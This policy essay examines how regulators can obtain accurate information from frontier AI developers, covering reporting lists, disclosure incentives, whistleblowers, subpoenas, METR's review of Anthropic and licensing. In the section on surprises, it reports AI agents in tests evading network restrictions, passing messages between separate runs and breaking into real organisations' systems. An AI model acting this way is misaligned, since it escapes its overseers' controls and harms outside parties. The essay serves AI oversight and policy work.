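California already has a management-based rule, which requires large developers to write and follow a safety framework. Such a rule leaves most choices to the company but gives officials more to understand. Coglianese and Lazer argue that if a firm has little reason of its own to plan well or to carry out its plan, the regulator has to be able to evaluate the firm's data, judge whether the plan fits the data and check that the firm follows it. If the firm would benefit from acting on what it finds, the regulator may only need to make sure that it does the analysis. Massachusetts requires firms that use large amounts of toxic chemicals to plan reductions but not to carry out the plans. In one survey, about 80% of facilities reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified.

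How much officials need to see depends on the developer's own incentives. A company will usually want to fix a fault that would embarrass it in front of customers, so evidence that it searched properly for such faults may be enough. It has much less reason to postpone a profitable training run, so for that decision officials need to see its analysis as well as its conclusion.

American food safety rules show what can happen when a regulator has the right to see plans but too few people to assess them. Firms must identify the points where food could become contaminated and set limits for each. The Department of Agriculture had inspectors in every meat plant, yet officials in two of its largest inspection offices said reviewing all the plans could take up to five more years. The Food and Drug Administration inspected fish processors only once a year and looked at a single product line. In about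 half of the inspections that line was not running, so the inspectors could only review paperwork. Three years after the rules took effect, most fish processors still had plans that did not comply.

Yet the rules seem to have done some good. Coglianese and Crum cite research that found fewer foodborne illnesses after the food safety rules came in, and less toxic air pollution in states that required firms to plan how to prevent it. This suggests that some of the benefit comes from making firms plan, even if officials are slow to read the results. Officials who oversee a handful of AI developers could read every plan, which food inspectors could not, but those plans would change much faster than food safety plans.

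*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) applies similar thinking to frontier AI. It compares broad principles, such as that systems should be safe and secure, with specific rules, such as following a set protocol to test for dangerous abilities. Rules are easier to enforce and tell developers exactly what to do, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. The paper recommends starting mostly with principles, having regulators and third parties closely oversee how companies apply them, and urgently building up regulators' expertise. The approach should probably become more rule-based over time. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on AI regulation in Britain, builds on this idea by pairing principles with a duty to give regulators relevant information.

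Schuett and colleagues list seven assumptions behind their advice, and two of them are in tension. They assume that regulators have limited expertise and access to information, but also that regulators are better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed rules. The second assumption is plausible, since it is easier to find a flaw in one company's safety plan than to write a plan for every company. But regulators can find the flaw only if they can see the plan and the evidence behind it. A regulator that adopted broad principles without close oversight would have to take each company's word that it was complying.

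Under this approach, regulators need the most information at the beginning. Once everyone agrees on a good test for a particular danger, regulators can ask for the result instead of the company's reasoning about which test to use. They would still need some broader information to notice when the test had stopped working.

### Sorting the candidate lists

Researchers have drawn up lists of what developers should report, and the decision test can help sort the items. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, began from commitments that sixteen companies made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul to assess risks before and during training, be open about how they did so, and share more sensitive details with trusted bodies such as their home governments. Belfield proposed eight groups of items that companies could share before a frontier training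 run. Charnock and colleagues wrote fifteen questions about internal deployment, grouped under capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance.

The table below applies the test to Belfield's training items and to the main internal-use items that Charnock and colleagues considered. It assumes a regulator that can question a company, arrange government tests and require a particular safeguard.

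| Concerns | Item | An answer that would change what officials do | When officials need it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Expected start and end dates | The run ends while government testers are busy with another model | Before training |
| Training | Expected computing power | The amount brings the run under the law | Before training |
| Training | Description of the data | The data include many biological sequences | Before training, in summary |
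| Training | Expected abilities and nearness to risk thresholds | The company expects to cross a threshold before the safeguards are ready | Before training |
| Training | Monitoring during the run | The company plans no safety tests until the end | Before training |
| Training | Security | Protection falls below the level in the company's own policy | Before training, with details on request |
| Training | Evaluators, their resources and their time | Outside testers will have one week | Before training |
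| Training | Location, owner and size of the computing cluster | The site or its owner raises a security concern | Before training |
| Training | The cluster's energy source | None, for a safety regulator | Not for safety decisions |
| Internal use | How internal models' abilities differ from those of public models | Hacking ability has jumped | Before wide use |
| Internal use | Tasks, and time without human steering | The model will work on its successor for days at a time | Before wide use, then regularly |
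| Internal use | Safeguards, and attempts to defeat them | Nobody has tried to fool the monitors | Before wide use |
| Internal use | Worrying behaviours that staff monitor, and planned responses | Staff have no plan for withdrawing the model | Before wide use |
| Internal use | Share of changes to training that human experts review | The share has dropped sharply | Regularly |
| Internal use | Scores on public benchmarks | A sudden jump, unless models already score near the top | With each major new model |
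| Internal use | Number of active deployments and how long each has run | Rarely any | On request |

Most of Belfield's items pass, partly because he chose them with particular uses in mind. Dates would let government testers reserve staff and could shorten the evaluation. He included the energy source because it helps people estimate emissions, which could matter to an environmental regulator. He also had a wider audience in mind than regulators. Schools and retraining services might want to know that a powerful model is coming, and their decisions count too, but they need much less detail to make them.

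Some items are useful mainly because they help officials check others. Belfield points out that a run's length, computing power, amount of data and expected ability should be roughly in proportion, based on research into how models improve with scale. If a company reports an enormous run but expects only a modest improvement, officials have a reason to ask why. An item can therefore pass the test even if it would not prompt an intervention itself, as long as it could lead officials to doubt an answer to another question that would.

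The forecast of the model's abilities is the most useful item and the least reliable. If the company expects the model to cross a threshold, officials know which safeguards to ask about. But a forecast that it will stay below every threshold deserves less weight, because training can produce surprises. Belfield's item on monitoring during the run partly addresses this, because officials can learn from it whether the company would notice them.

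Charnock and colleagues chose four questions to ask first because they thought these offered significant benefits with little burden on companies. They cover worrying behaviours and the planned responses, differences in ability between internal and public models, the safeguards in place, and what share of changes to the training process human experts review. The first three pass the test easily, since officials could act on a bad answer straight away.

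The question about human review is less straightforward, because nobody knows what a safe share would be. An official who learns that experts review 60% of changes cannot tell whether to worry, though a fall from 90% to 60% in three months would be a good reason to ask questions. Charnock and colleagues suggest that a later version could also track the defects found, which would help more. If reviewers found many serious errors in the changes they checked, the unchecked ones would probably contain errors too. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes surveying how companies use AI in high-stakes decisions, such as whether to begin a training run. The answers would be hard to judge for the same reason, and would be most useful when compared over time.

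Some of the other questions do less well on this test. Charnock and colleagues concede that the most capable models may be nearing the top of the benchmarks they recommend, and a score that officials could have guessed will not change their minds. They also considered asking how many internal deployments are active and how long each has run, but gave this a lower priority. That seems right, because officials who already know what the models do and who monitors them would seldom act differently on learning that there were twelve deployments instead of nine.

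Neither list includes a direct question about what result would make a company delay or cancel its plan. Belfield's item on monitoring and the question about planned responses come close. Officials would learn from an explicit answer which test results to watch for and whether the company had considered stopping.

An item can pass the test for officials but not for the public. Belfield suggests, for instance, that a company could say publicly that its security is sufficient but give the details only to the government, since publishing them could help an attacker. Commercial sensitivity raises separate legal questions.

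### Surprises and information overload

A list made this way contains only what officials can already imagine needing. In May 2026, OpenAI engineers noticed some unauthorised network traffic, but they did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. According to a scientific panel established by the UN, whose account Rosenbacke and colleagues summarise, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and security tests had evaded network restrictions, communicated between runs that were supposed to be separate, and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, another AI company. Few officials would have thought in April to ask whether models in separate tests were leaving messages for each other.

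Asking for everything might not have helped either, since engineers who knew the system had seen the traffic and missed what it meant. An open question, such as "What have staff seen since the last report that they cannot explain?", would have had a better chance. That question passes the decision test because many possible answers would lead officials to act, even though nobody could list them in advance. Charnock and colleagues also allow for the unexpected. They want companies to report new uses of AI on privileged tasks, such as generating training data, even when the company believes its earlier safety case covers them.

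Officials can also require companies to keep records without handing them over. If something goes wrong, investigators can then examine records from months earlier. Unless that happens, the government has no extra material to read or leak. Bank and nuclear regulators go further, with standing rights to ask about almost anything.

Some problems become visible only when someone looks across several companies. After OpenAI disclosed its incident, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations. It found three cases, and later a fourth, in which its models had reached the internet from a test environment and gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic already had the transcripts, but it seems not to have known what to look for until OpenAI's disclosure. An authority that receives reports from every developer could tell the others what to look for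 sooner, even when the first company would rather not publish. This is a good reason to collect somewhat more information than a strict reading of the test would allow, especially about faults and near misses.

Collecting too much information is also a danger. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, studied how American agencies write regulations, particularly on pollution. She argued that well-funded groups can control the outcome without persuading anyone, by sending an agency more technical material than its staff and the other participants can handle. This can happen even when officials are determined to resist it, or when nobody intends it. She blames a lack of filters, because the law gives participants little reason to condense what they submit.

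The comparison with reports about AI plans is imperfect, because an agency writing a regulation must by law consider all the comments it receives, while a regulator reading a company's report can usually set most of it aside. But the danger is greater for AI in another way, because the reports would often be confidential. When an agency writes a rule in public, campaign groups and rival firms can at least try to pick out what matters. Only the regulator's own staff would read a confidential report on a training run, so a company could put an awkward fact on page 400 without any outsider noticing.

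Companies also object to the burden of reporting. Belfield argues that it would be small, since a developer already knows when, where and how it will train a model, and writing this down costs a tiny fraction of what the run does. He is probably right about most of the items on his list. Charnock and colleagues did not analyse the costs of their proposal, but they expect them to be highest at the start, when a company has to compile an inventory of its internal models. Staff time may be a bigger problem than money. The people best able to explain a model's safeguards are often the few who test and repair them. A duty that took up a tenth of their time could make the models less safe even if it cost the company almost nothing.

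More selective reporting would help both companies and regulators. Maheshwari and colleagues would generally limit an internal-use report to the company's most capable or highest-risk model. Charnock and colleagues would tie a report's length to how much has changed, so that a company whose risks are largely the same can mostly reaffirm its last report. A regulator could also set a page limit, require the company to put its worst finding first, and leave the supporting evidence with the company until someone asks for it. Officials would then have to make sure that the short report was honest.

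## Getting accurate information from firms with reason to withhold it

A company can make a short report misleading without including anything false. It can leave out a test that went badly, or describe a decision as an idea still under discussion. Officials often cannot tell, because the company holds the relevant records. Regulators of cigarettes, chemicals and mutual funds faced the same problem long before AI. *Seeking Truth for Power* (Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson, 2004) analysed it as a game between an industry and its regulator.

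### The information game

What one firm reveals can help the regulator write rules for the whole industry. If one cigarette maker explains how it controls nicotine levels, officials learn what every cigarette maker could do, and the firm cannot take the information back. So the firms all gain if they all keep quiet, and doing so usually has no downside for them. But one firm may do better by talking. A rule that adds $10 to its cost per unit can help it if the rule adds $20 to its competitors' costs.

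Coglianese and colleagues illustrate this with two invented games between Firm A and Firm B. In each pair of numbers below, A's payoff comes first, and higher is better.

| | Both stay silent | Only A talks | Only B talks | Both talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The firms have equal interests | 10, 10 | 8, 0 | 0, 8 | 6, 6 |
| B can gain by talking | 10, 10 | 8, 0 | 0, 11 | 4, 6 |

When the firms have equal interests, each prefers silence as long as it expects the other to stay silent, because 10 beats 8. If it expects the other to talk, it should talk too, because 6 beats 0. Silence therefore depends on trust, and it doesn't take much doubt to break it. With these numbers, a firm should talk once it thinks there is more than a one in four chance that the other will. (At exactly one in four, talking and silence both have an expected payoff of 7.5.)

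When B can gain by talking, it does best to talk whatever A does. A can work this out, so it talks too and gets 4 instead of 0. The regulator hears from both firms, and both end up worse off than if both had kept quiet. Officials can sometimes bring this about by offering a reward. If B's payoff for talking alone had been 9, a reward worth two more points would have been enough to make it talk. Prosecutors do something similar when they offer a deal to a minor member of a conspiracy.

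Industries keep information from regulators by punishing firms that share it. A former vice-president of a large retail company told the researchers that, after his firm cooperated with regulators, competitors sometimes tried to delay its new construction projects. Employees who talk risk more, since they can lose their jobs and struggle to find work elsewhere in the industry.

### How regulators can break the silence

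Officials can look for the firm that regulation would hurt least. In the 1970s, makers of aerosol sprays tried to stay united against a ban on chlorofluorocarbons, the propellants that damage the ozone layer, but S.C. Johnson announced that it would stop using them. It had developed water-based propellants twenty years earlier and used the harmful ones in only a small fraction of its aerosols, so a ban would hurt it less than its rivals. Officials also learned from its announcement that a ban was feasible.

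If firms have no reason to talk, officials can try to give them one. They can threaten penalties for refusing to answer, or design a rule that is less strict for firms that helped. They can also make clear that they will regulate with or without the industry's help, which may lead firms to offer information to avoid a badly designed rule. Coglianese and colleagues advise officials to look for willing sources before compelling anyone, because compulsion creates hostility that can be hard to undo. They make an exception for urgent problems and for industries where nobody is likely to cooperate.

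These strategies work best informally, because rivals cannot punish a firm if they don't know it talked. Officials can protect a source by using a fact only after confirming it elsewhere. Informal conversations also produce better answers, because a firm that receives a formal demand tends to give only what officials asked for, while a cooperative one will answer follow-up questions and put its numbers in context.

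Secrecy protects firms that share information, but it can also let a firm that officials trust steer them towards rules that hurt its competitors, because neither the competitors nor the public can rebut claims they never hear. Coglianese and colleagues accept this risk and conclude that administrative law should balance the openness that prevents abuse against the secrecy needed to keep firms sharing information.

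Some tactics that have been suggested for getting information from firms would work badly for regulating AI. Officials may pretend to know more than they do, or collect small pieces of information from many people so that none of them sees what the pieces reveal together. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did something like this when its investigators asked tobacco farmers about experimental crops. An AI regulator would deal with the same few companies for years, and they would soon learn to distrust it.

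### An industry that competes on safety

The game only partly describes AI developers. There are so few companies that each can easily guess who talked, which should make it easier for them all to stay silent. Yet the leading companies have not kept quiet on the largest question. Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who writes a newsletter about AI, reproduced a joint statement whose signatories include chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They warned that leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow that work. An industry that mainly wanted to avoid regulation would be unlikely to sign this. But each signatory risks little by joining a shared warning, because it reveals nothing about any one company's plans.

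A company that presents itself as careful can also gain from admitting faults. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report contained several embarrassing facts that outsiders could hardly have discovered. One was that filters meant to stop its models helping with biological weapons did not run on contractors' chats for about eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The risk report also covered agents that had worked unmonitored with access to sensitive resources, one of several problems thezvi lists in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

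This kind of candour is valuable, but officials cannot rely on it. A company has more reason to admit a fault that is likely to come out anyway than one that nobody else could find. Coglianese and colleagues also simplified the game by assuming that firms either tell the whole truth or say nothing, which they acknowledged leaves out selective disclosure and spin. AI developers publish hundreds of pages about their models, so what they choose to disclose matters more than whether they disclose anything.

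Tobacco companies hid facts from the government because the government might act on them, whereas AI developers mostly say they are keeping information from each other. If that is their whole reason, they should be willing to share the information with an agency that can keep it confidential. A company that still refuses either doubts the agency's security or has something it doesn't want officials to know.

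### Penalties, and rules that assume the worst

Laws against false statements deter lies that someone could later prove. Eli Lilly left overseas deaths out of its application to sell the drug Oraflex in the United States. The drug reportedly caused about 50 deaths in the United States before the company withdrew it and pleaded guilty. Coglianese and colleagues point out that deterrence depends on both the size of the penalty and the chance of discovery. If a false statement would earn a company $10 million and officials have a one in five chance of discovering it, the penalty has to exceed $50 million to deter the lie. California's SB 53 caps civil penalties at $1 million per violation, which is tiny beside the cost of a large training run. The European Commission's maximum fine, 3% of worldwide turnover, would be a more serious threat. Penalties on individuals can also help, and since 2002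 American law has required chief executives to personally certify their companies' financial filings.

Omissions are much harder to prove than lies. American chemical companies have to send the Environmental Protection Agency their studies of toxic substances, and those that didn't faced fines of up to $25,000 a day for each violation. When the agency offered to waive penalties for companies that came forward, they handed over 11,000 old studies they had failed to submit.

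A regulator can deal with some omissions by treating a missing answer as a bad one. For example, a company that does not show how it protects its model's weights would have to follow the rules for a company with no protection. Suppose three developers' security would score 90, 60 and 30 out of 100, and officials assume each silent company has the average score of all the silent companies. All three start silent, so officials assume 60, and the best company discloses its score. The average of the other two is 45, so the middle one discloses too, which leaves only the worst company silent. Economists call this unravelling, and it happens faster if officials assume the worst from the start.

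Unravelling works only if companies know the answers and officials can check them. A developer that never tested its security can honestly say that it doesn't know its score. Coglianese and colleagues observe that ignorance can benefit a firm if knowledge would bring pressure to make expensive changes. The rule would therefore have to treat "we haven't tested this" as silence. Even then, officials can learn nothing from a company's silence on a question they never thought to ask.

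### Whistleblowers

Employees can reveal problems that officials never thought to ask about. In 2003, a tip to New York's attorney general about improper trading in mutual funds led to a federal investigation and new rules. When the FDA was building its case against tobacco companies, its investigators sought out current and former employees. After promising confidentiality, the investigators needed little more than an appeal to civic duty to persuade most of them to talk.

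Legal protection makes it safer for employees to speak up. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission bars nuclear companies from punishing employees who report violations to it and from making settlements that stop employees from speaking to it. California's SB 53 protects staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents at frontier developers. They can tell the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a breach of the law, or about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also give these staff an anonymous way to raise concerns internally.

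These protections cover only some of the people who know about a company's plans. Someone who books computing time for a training run may know its date and size months ahead without having a job in safety. Changing a plan is usually neither illegal nor dangerous in itself, so an employee who reports a change may not qualify for protection. Still, a whistleblower may be the only source who can tell officials in time that a company does not intend to do what it has told them. Officials cannot arrange for a whistleblower to come forward when they need one, and they have to check what they hear, since an employee may know only part of the plan or have a grudge.

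### Compulsory orders

American courts usually let an agency demand documents and answers if Congress has authorized it to and the questions concern its work. They have even accepted "official curiosity" as a sufficient reason. Requiring answers also has an advantage over inviting them, because it reaches companies with bad news as well as those with good news.

Section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission's founding statute lets the agency, which enforces American consumer protection and competition law, order companies to answer written questions even if it does not suspect them of breaking the law. In January 2024 it sent such orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, asking about cloud companies' investments in AI developers. Its staff published their findings a year later. A study like this can explain how an industry works, but a developer could plan, train and release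 a model before the study came out.

In October 2026, CBS News reported that the FTC had confirmed subpoenaing Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation of possible consumer protection violations. The agency reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. With subpoenas, investigators can get emails and test results that staff wrote before anyone expected an official to read them, and look for differences between what a company knew and what it told customers. But the FTC's power is tied to its job of stopping unfair and deceptive business practices, so a dangerous training run that misled no customer might be outside the scope of the investigation.

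Coglianese and colleagues identify two other weaknesses of compulsory demands. Officials need to know enough to ask the right question, because firms rarely volunteer more than the order requires. Incomplete answers are also very hard to detect, unlike refusals. A determined company can contest a subpoena for a long time, and the FDA had no general subpoena power when it investigated tobacco.

Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, American agencies need White House approval before they put the same questions to ten or more companies. There are few frontier developers, so an agency could question, say, five of them about their next training runs without that approval.

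### Comparing what companies tell different audiences

Companies describe themselves differently depending on what they want from their audience. Tobacco companies told the public little about nicotine, but they touted their methods of controlling it in patent applications. The FDA used those applications as evidence that cigarettes were sophisticated devices for delivering a drug.

Securities filings offer a similar check on AI developers. A company selling shares wants to impress investors but can be sued for misleading them, so it has reasons both to describe its progress and to admit its risks. Anthropic disclosed its pretraining delay in an October 2026 filing, and in an amended filing on 10 November it told investors that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress in its own safety policy. It said it based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed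 in current ones. An official who had read only the company's August risk report would have learned something new from the amended filing.

Securities filings are of limited use for learning about plans because companies write them for investors. A delay that costs money will probably appear, but a decision to give outside testers one week instead of four may not. Companies that have not offered shares to the public do not have to file. Lawyers also pad filings with warnings about things that might go wrong, which makes it hard to pick out a warning about something that has already gone wrong.

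### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Third-party assessors can examine evidence that a company will not publish. METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic is among the most detailed examples so far. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR mostly used to analyse data.

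*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes much of METR's own account of its access to Anthropic. Anthropic provided benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute figures, records of improvements in its methods, staff numbers, internal surveys and forecasts of a future model's results. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees, but the interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information it considered too sensitive. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models.

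To estimate the speed-up, METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. It compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. Unreleased models have no launch date, so METR dated them by the day most of Anthropic's staff gained access. It found that scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before.

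Anthropic's published estimate, in the documentation for Haiku 5.5, was 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's estimate was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. As thezvi notes, outsiders who could see only the public models could have argued that progress jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos model, and otherwise continued at its old pace.

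The estimate's 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but Brinsa points out that this covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models to include. Under other reasonable assumptions, METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. When it included every developer's models, the figure fell to 1.4. That could mean the index had understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Overall, METR judged the speed-up to be about 2, though some of its team disagreed, and it said 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it.

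METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026, but thought that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Its evidence on AI's share was weaker. In informal emoji polls on Slack, employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these answers very little weight, because a researcher who sets up experiments faster may still have to wait for computers to run them. One employee thought that hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up.

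METR's full report ran to about 100 pages before Anthropic removed most of the key evidence. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who oversees Anthropic's safety policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he said that explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up in Anthropic's AI development would be commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. His second reason has some force, since helping rivals speed up would add to the danger METR was assessing. But it applies only to publication, so it doesn't justify withholding the same pages from an official who is bound to secrecy.

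Under an advance agreement, METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. METR also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

### The August report that understated the pace

METR also compared the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with a private version. According to Brinsa, Anthropic said in the public version that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and called that estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one indicator in the private report implied a speed-up of 1.97. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports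 METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

A ban on false statements would probably not have caught this, because the public sentence matched the company's central estimate but left out its doubts. Anthropic could defend the sentence as honest, and SB 53 exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. Only someone with access to both versions could notice the difference.

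The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets an early warning threshold for automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

METR (2026) also found that the earlier, February 2026 version of Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because its staff survey had a small sample and poorly framed questions. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, that version relied heavily on unpublished evidence, some of which METR had seen only through other work with Anthropic. By the autumn, METR was getting much of the underlying data directly. Repeated reviews seem to have helped,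 although each depended on Anthropic's agreement.

### What a public authority could have learned

An authority entitled to see the private risk report could have known in August that Anthropic thought it might already have passed a factor of two. The public learned this twelve weeks later, on 5 November, and in the meantime Anthropic had finished training at least one more model.

The authority could also have read what Anthropic removed from METR's report, including a detailed analysis of possible shortages of computing power, data or ideas that might slow further progress. METR saw no sign that any of these would stop progress in the next 12 months, but readers cannot examine its reasons. The forecasts for a future model would have been especially useful to officials interested in plans, who could have compared them with the finished model.

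An authority with legal powers could have gone further than METR by insisting on the information that Anthropic withheld and asking employees about the excluded topics. It could also have demanded the same data from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which might have explained why METR's estimate fell to 1.4 when other companies were included. METR has worked with several of these developers, but it can see and use a developer's data only with that developer's permission.

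More documents would not have settled the matter. Anthropic's own employees disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI, and METR changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it received more detailed information. METR's staff worked about 27 person-weeks over the eleven weeks. An agency without comparable expertise could have all the documents and still need to ask Anthropic what they meant.

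The commentator thezvi supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thinks legislators should see METR's full report. Investigators usually have to guess which documents exist when they issue a subpoena, but METR has publicly described this report, and its table of redactions lists the important gaps.

### When the plan changes

A ban on false statements does not help officials when a company reports a plan honestly and later abandons it. Outsiders can easily miss such a change even when the original commitment was public, as with Anthropic's safety policy. In 2023 the company promised to define the fourth level of its safety scale by the time its models reached the third. It released its first third-level model in May 2025 without having published everything it had promised about the fourth, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling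 on its Safety Commitments*. The company's list of policy versions did not highlight the change, which readers could find only in a marked-up document linked from the same page.

Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated, that it had changed how the levels worked in October 2024, and that its current policy sets thresholds for the fourth level. Those thresholds do not include the detailed warning-sign tests the company first promised. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has also criticised a last-minute change to Anthropic's security requirements, and complained that outsiders have little insight into whether it complies with its own policy.

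Officials could require companies to update their reports when their plans change. Suppose a developer reports in January that it will start a training run on 1 April and give outside testers four weeks with the finished model. In March it moves the start to 8 April and cuts the testers' time to one week. If it had to report every change, officials would soon receive many updates about small shifts in dates. A better rule would require prompt notice, before the change takes effect, whenever a company weakens a reported safeguard or makes the run much larger. Other changes, such as the new start date, could wait for the next regular report.

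American securities law shows why legislators would need to spell out a duty to update earlier reports. Courts agree that a company must correct a statement that was false when made, but they disagree about whether it must update one that was accurate at the time and has since become misleading. A duty to update also gives companies a reason to be vague, because a company that says only that it will allow "appropriate" testing never has to report a change. Officials can reduce this vagueness by asking for specific numbers and dates in the first report.

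Another approach is to let the company change its plans freely, as long as it later explains how its actions differed from what it reported. Britain's corporate governance code similarly lets listed companies depart from its provisions if they give reasons. Explanations take less work than constant updates and would show officials how the company weighs safety against other goals. But they come too late to affect the decision, and a company can usually think of a respectable reason afterwards. SB 53 already requires developers to justify material changes to their safety frameworks, but not changes to their plans for a particular model.

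Audits after the event can test whether the company ever meant what it reported. In the example, auditors could check whether the developer had reserved staff and computers for four weeks of outside testing. If it had reserved nothing, and had already promised customers a launch date that left room for only one week, the January report was probably false from the start. These checks depend on the company having kept its budgets, bookings and messages. Officials can require it to keep these records without collecting them.

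Auditors can also notice patterns that no single update would reveal. A developer might have a good reason for each of eight changes in two years, but officials should worry if seven of them shortened safety tests. With so few frontier developers, a regulator could audit all of them every year. That would also make the updates more trustworthy, since a company that expects auditors to read its bookings has less to gain by not reporting a change.

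## What operational control is, and when oversight becomes control

Officials take operational control of a developer when they choose what the company does. An official who audits its bookings every year learns a great deal about how the company makes decisions but doesn't make them. An agency might even have a desk in the developer's office without having operational control. A minister could take control with a single order to train a model for the army, even without ever visiting the company.

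Suppose a developer is choosing among three sizes of training run, two start dates and two ways of releasing the model (to everyone at once, or first to a few hundred testers). That makes 12 possible plans. If officials forbid the largest run, eight remain and the company still chooses among them. If officials also require the later date and the limited release, the company can choose only between a small run and a medium one. If they choose the size too, they have chosen the whole plan, even if the company's executives sign every document.

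Counting options is a crude measure, because some options matter far more than others. The company might care more about the largest run than about the dates and release methods combined. But the count shows that control comes in degrees.

### A scale of powers

A state can hold several powers over a company's plans. The table orders them by how much of the decision they leave to the company.

| Power | What officials can do about the April run | Who chooses the plan |
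|---|---|---|
| Receive notice | Learn its date and size | The company |
| Ask questions | Require an explanation of the safeguards | The company |
| Comment | Recommend more tests, which the company may decline to do | The company |
| Object for a time | Hold the run back for, say, 30 days | The company, after a wait |
| Veto | Forbid the run | The company, from the options that remain |
| Attach conditions | Allow the run only with certain security measures | Partly the company and partly the officials |
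| Direct | Order the company to train a different model | The officials |

Conditions come after the veto in this order because officials who set a condition write part of the company's plan themselves, whereas a veto leaves the company to come up with another plan. The order doesn't reflect how harsh each measure is. A company would usually prefer a condition to a refusal, and a 30-day objection that left an expensive data centre idle could cost it more than most conditions.

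Agencies usually hold more than one of these powers, and the stronger ones affect how companies respond to the weaker ones. For example, a company will find it hard to treat a recommendation as mere advice when the agency making it can also refuse permission.

### Where a licence belongs

Under a licensing law, an activity is illegal unless a public body permits it. The applicant proposes a plan, and the licensing body approves or rejects it. In its simplest form this is a veto, except that a company that needs a licence has to wait until officials act, while a company facing an ordinary veto can go ahead if they do nothing. An overworked licensing body can therefore stop a training run even if no official has decided to stop it.

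Detailed licence conditions shift decisions from the company to the state. If a condition requires the company to protect a model's weights against well-funded criminals, its engineers can still decide how. A licence that specified the data, the number of chips, the outside testers and the release date would leave the company little to decide. There is no sharp boundary between these cases, but it helps to ask whether the company could still meet every condition with a plan that officials did not expect.

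Licensing each model also requires officials to judge it before it exists. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that a model's abilities are hardest to establish while the company is still training it. They would have regulators focus on the developer's procedures and activities as a whole, such as how it guards valuable algorithms and screens for employees who might sabotage its systems. They don't say how strict the requirements should be. Their sample legal definition covers any developer that plans to spend more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the current year, so officials would need to know something about a company's plans just to tell whether the law applied.

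This approach would leave the choice of models to the company, which seems an advantage. It would also bring officials closer to hiring, internal management and other matters that a licence for a particular model need not cover. Requiring the company to screen its staff would be ordinary regulation, but an official who decided which applicants passed would be choosing the company's employees.

### A bill that stops short of a licence

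In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill that is hard to place on the scale between oversight and control. The database AGORA still listed it as a proposal in February 2026. The bill would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over material such as code, training data and model weights. A developer that did not comply would be barred from releasing its model and fined at least $1 million a day, whereas SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation.

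The bill resembles a licensing law in that it forbids release until the developer has met its duties to participate and provide information, but it sets no pass mark. The department would give the developer a report on the risks it found and could recommend ways to contain them. A company whose model did badly could apparently still release it. On the scale, the department would have a very strong power to ask questions, a power to comment, and no veto over a model it considered dangerous.

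The department might acquire something close to a veto through delay. The bill sets no deadline for the tests and does not specify when a developer has finished participating. If the department decided that participation lasted until testing ended, slow testing or repeated requests for more material would hold up a release for as long as they continued. A deadline would prevent this, as would a rule that a developer may release its model once it has answered a fixed list of questions.

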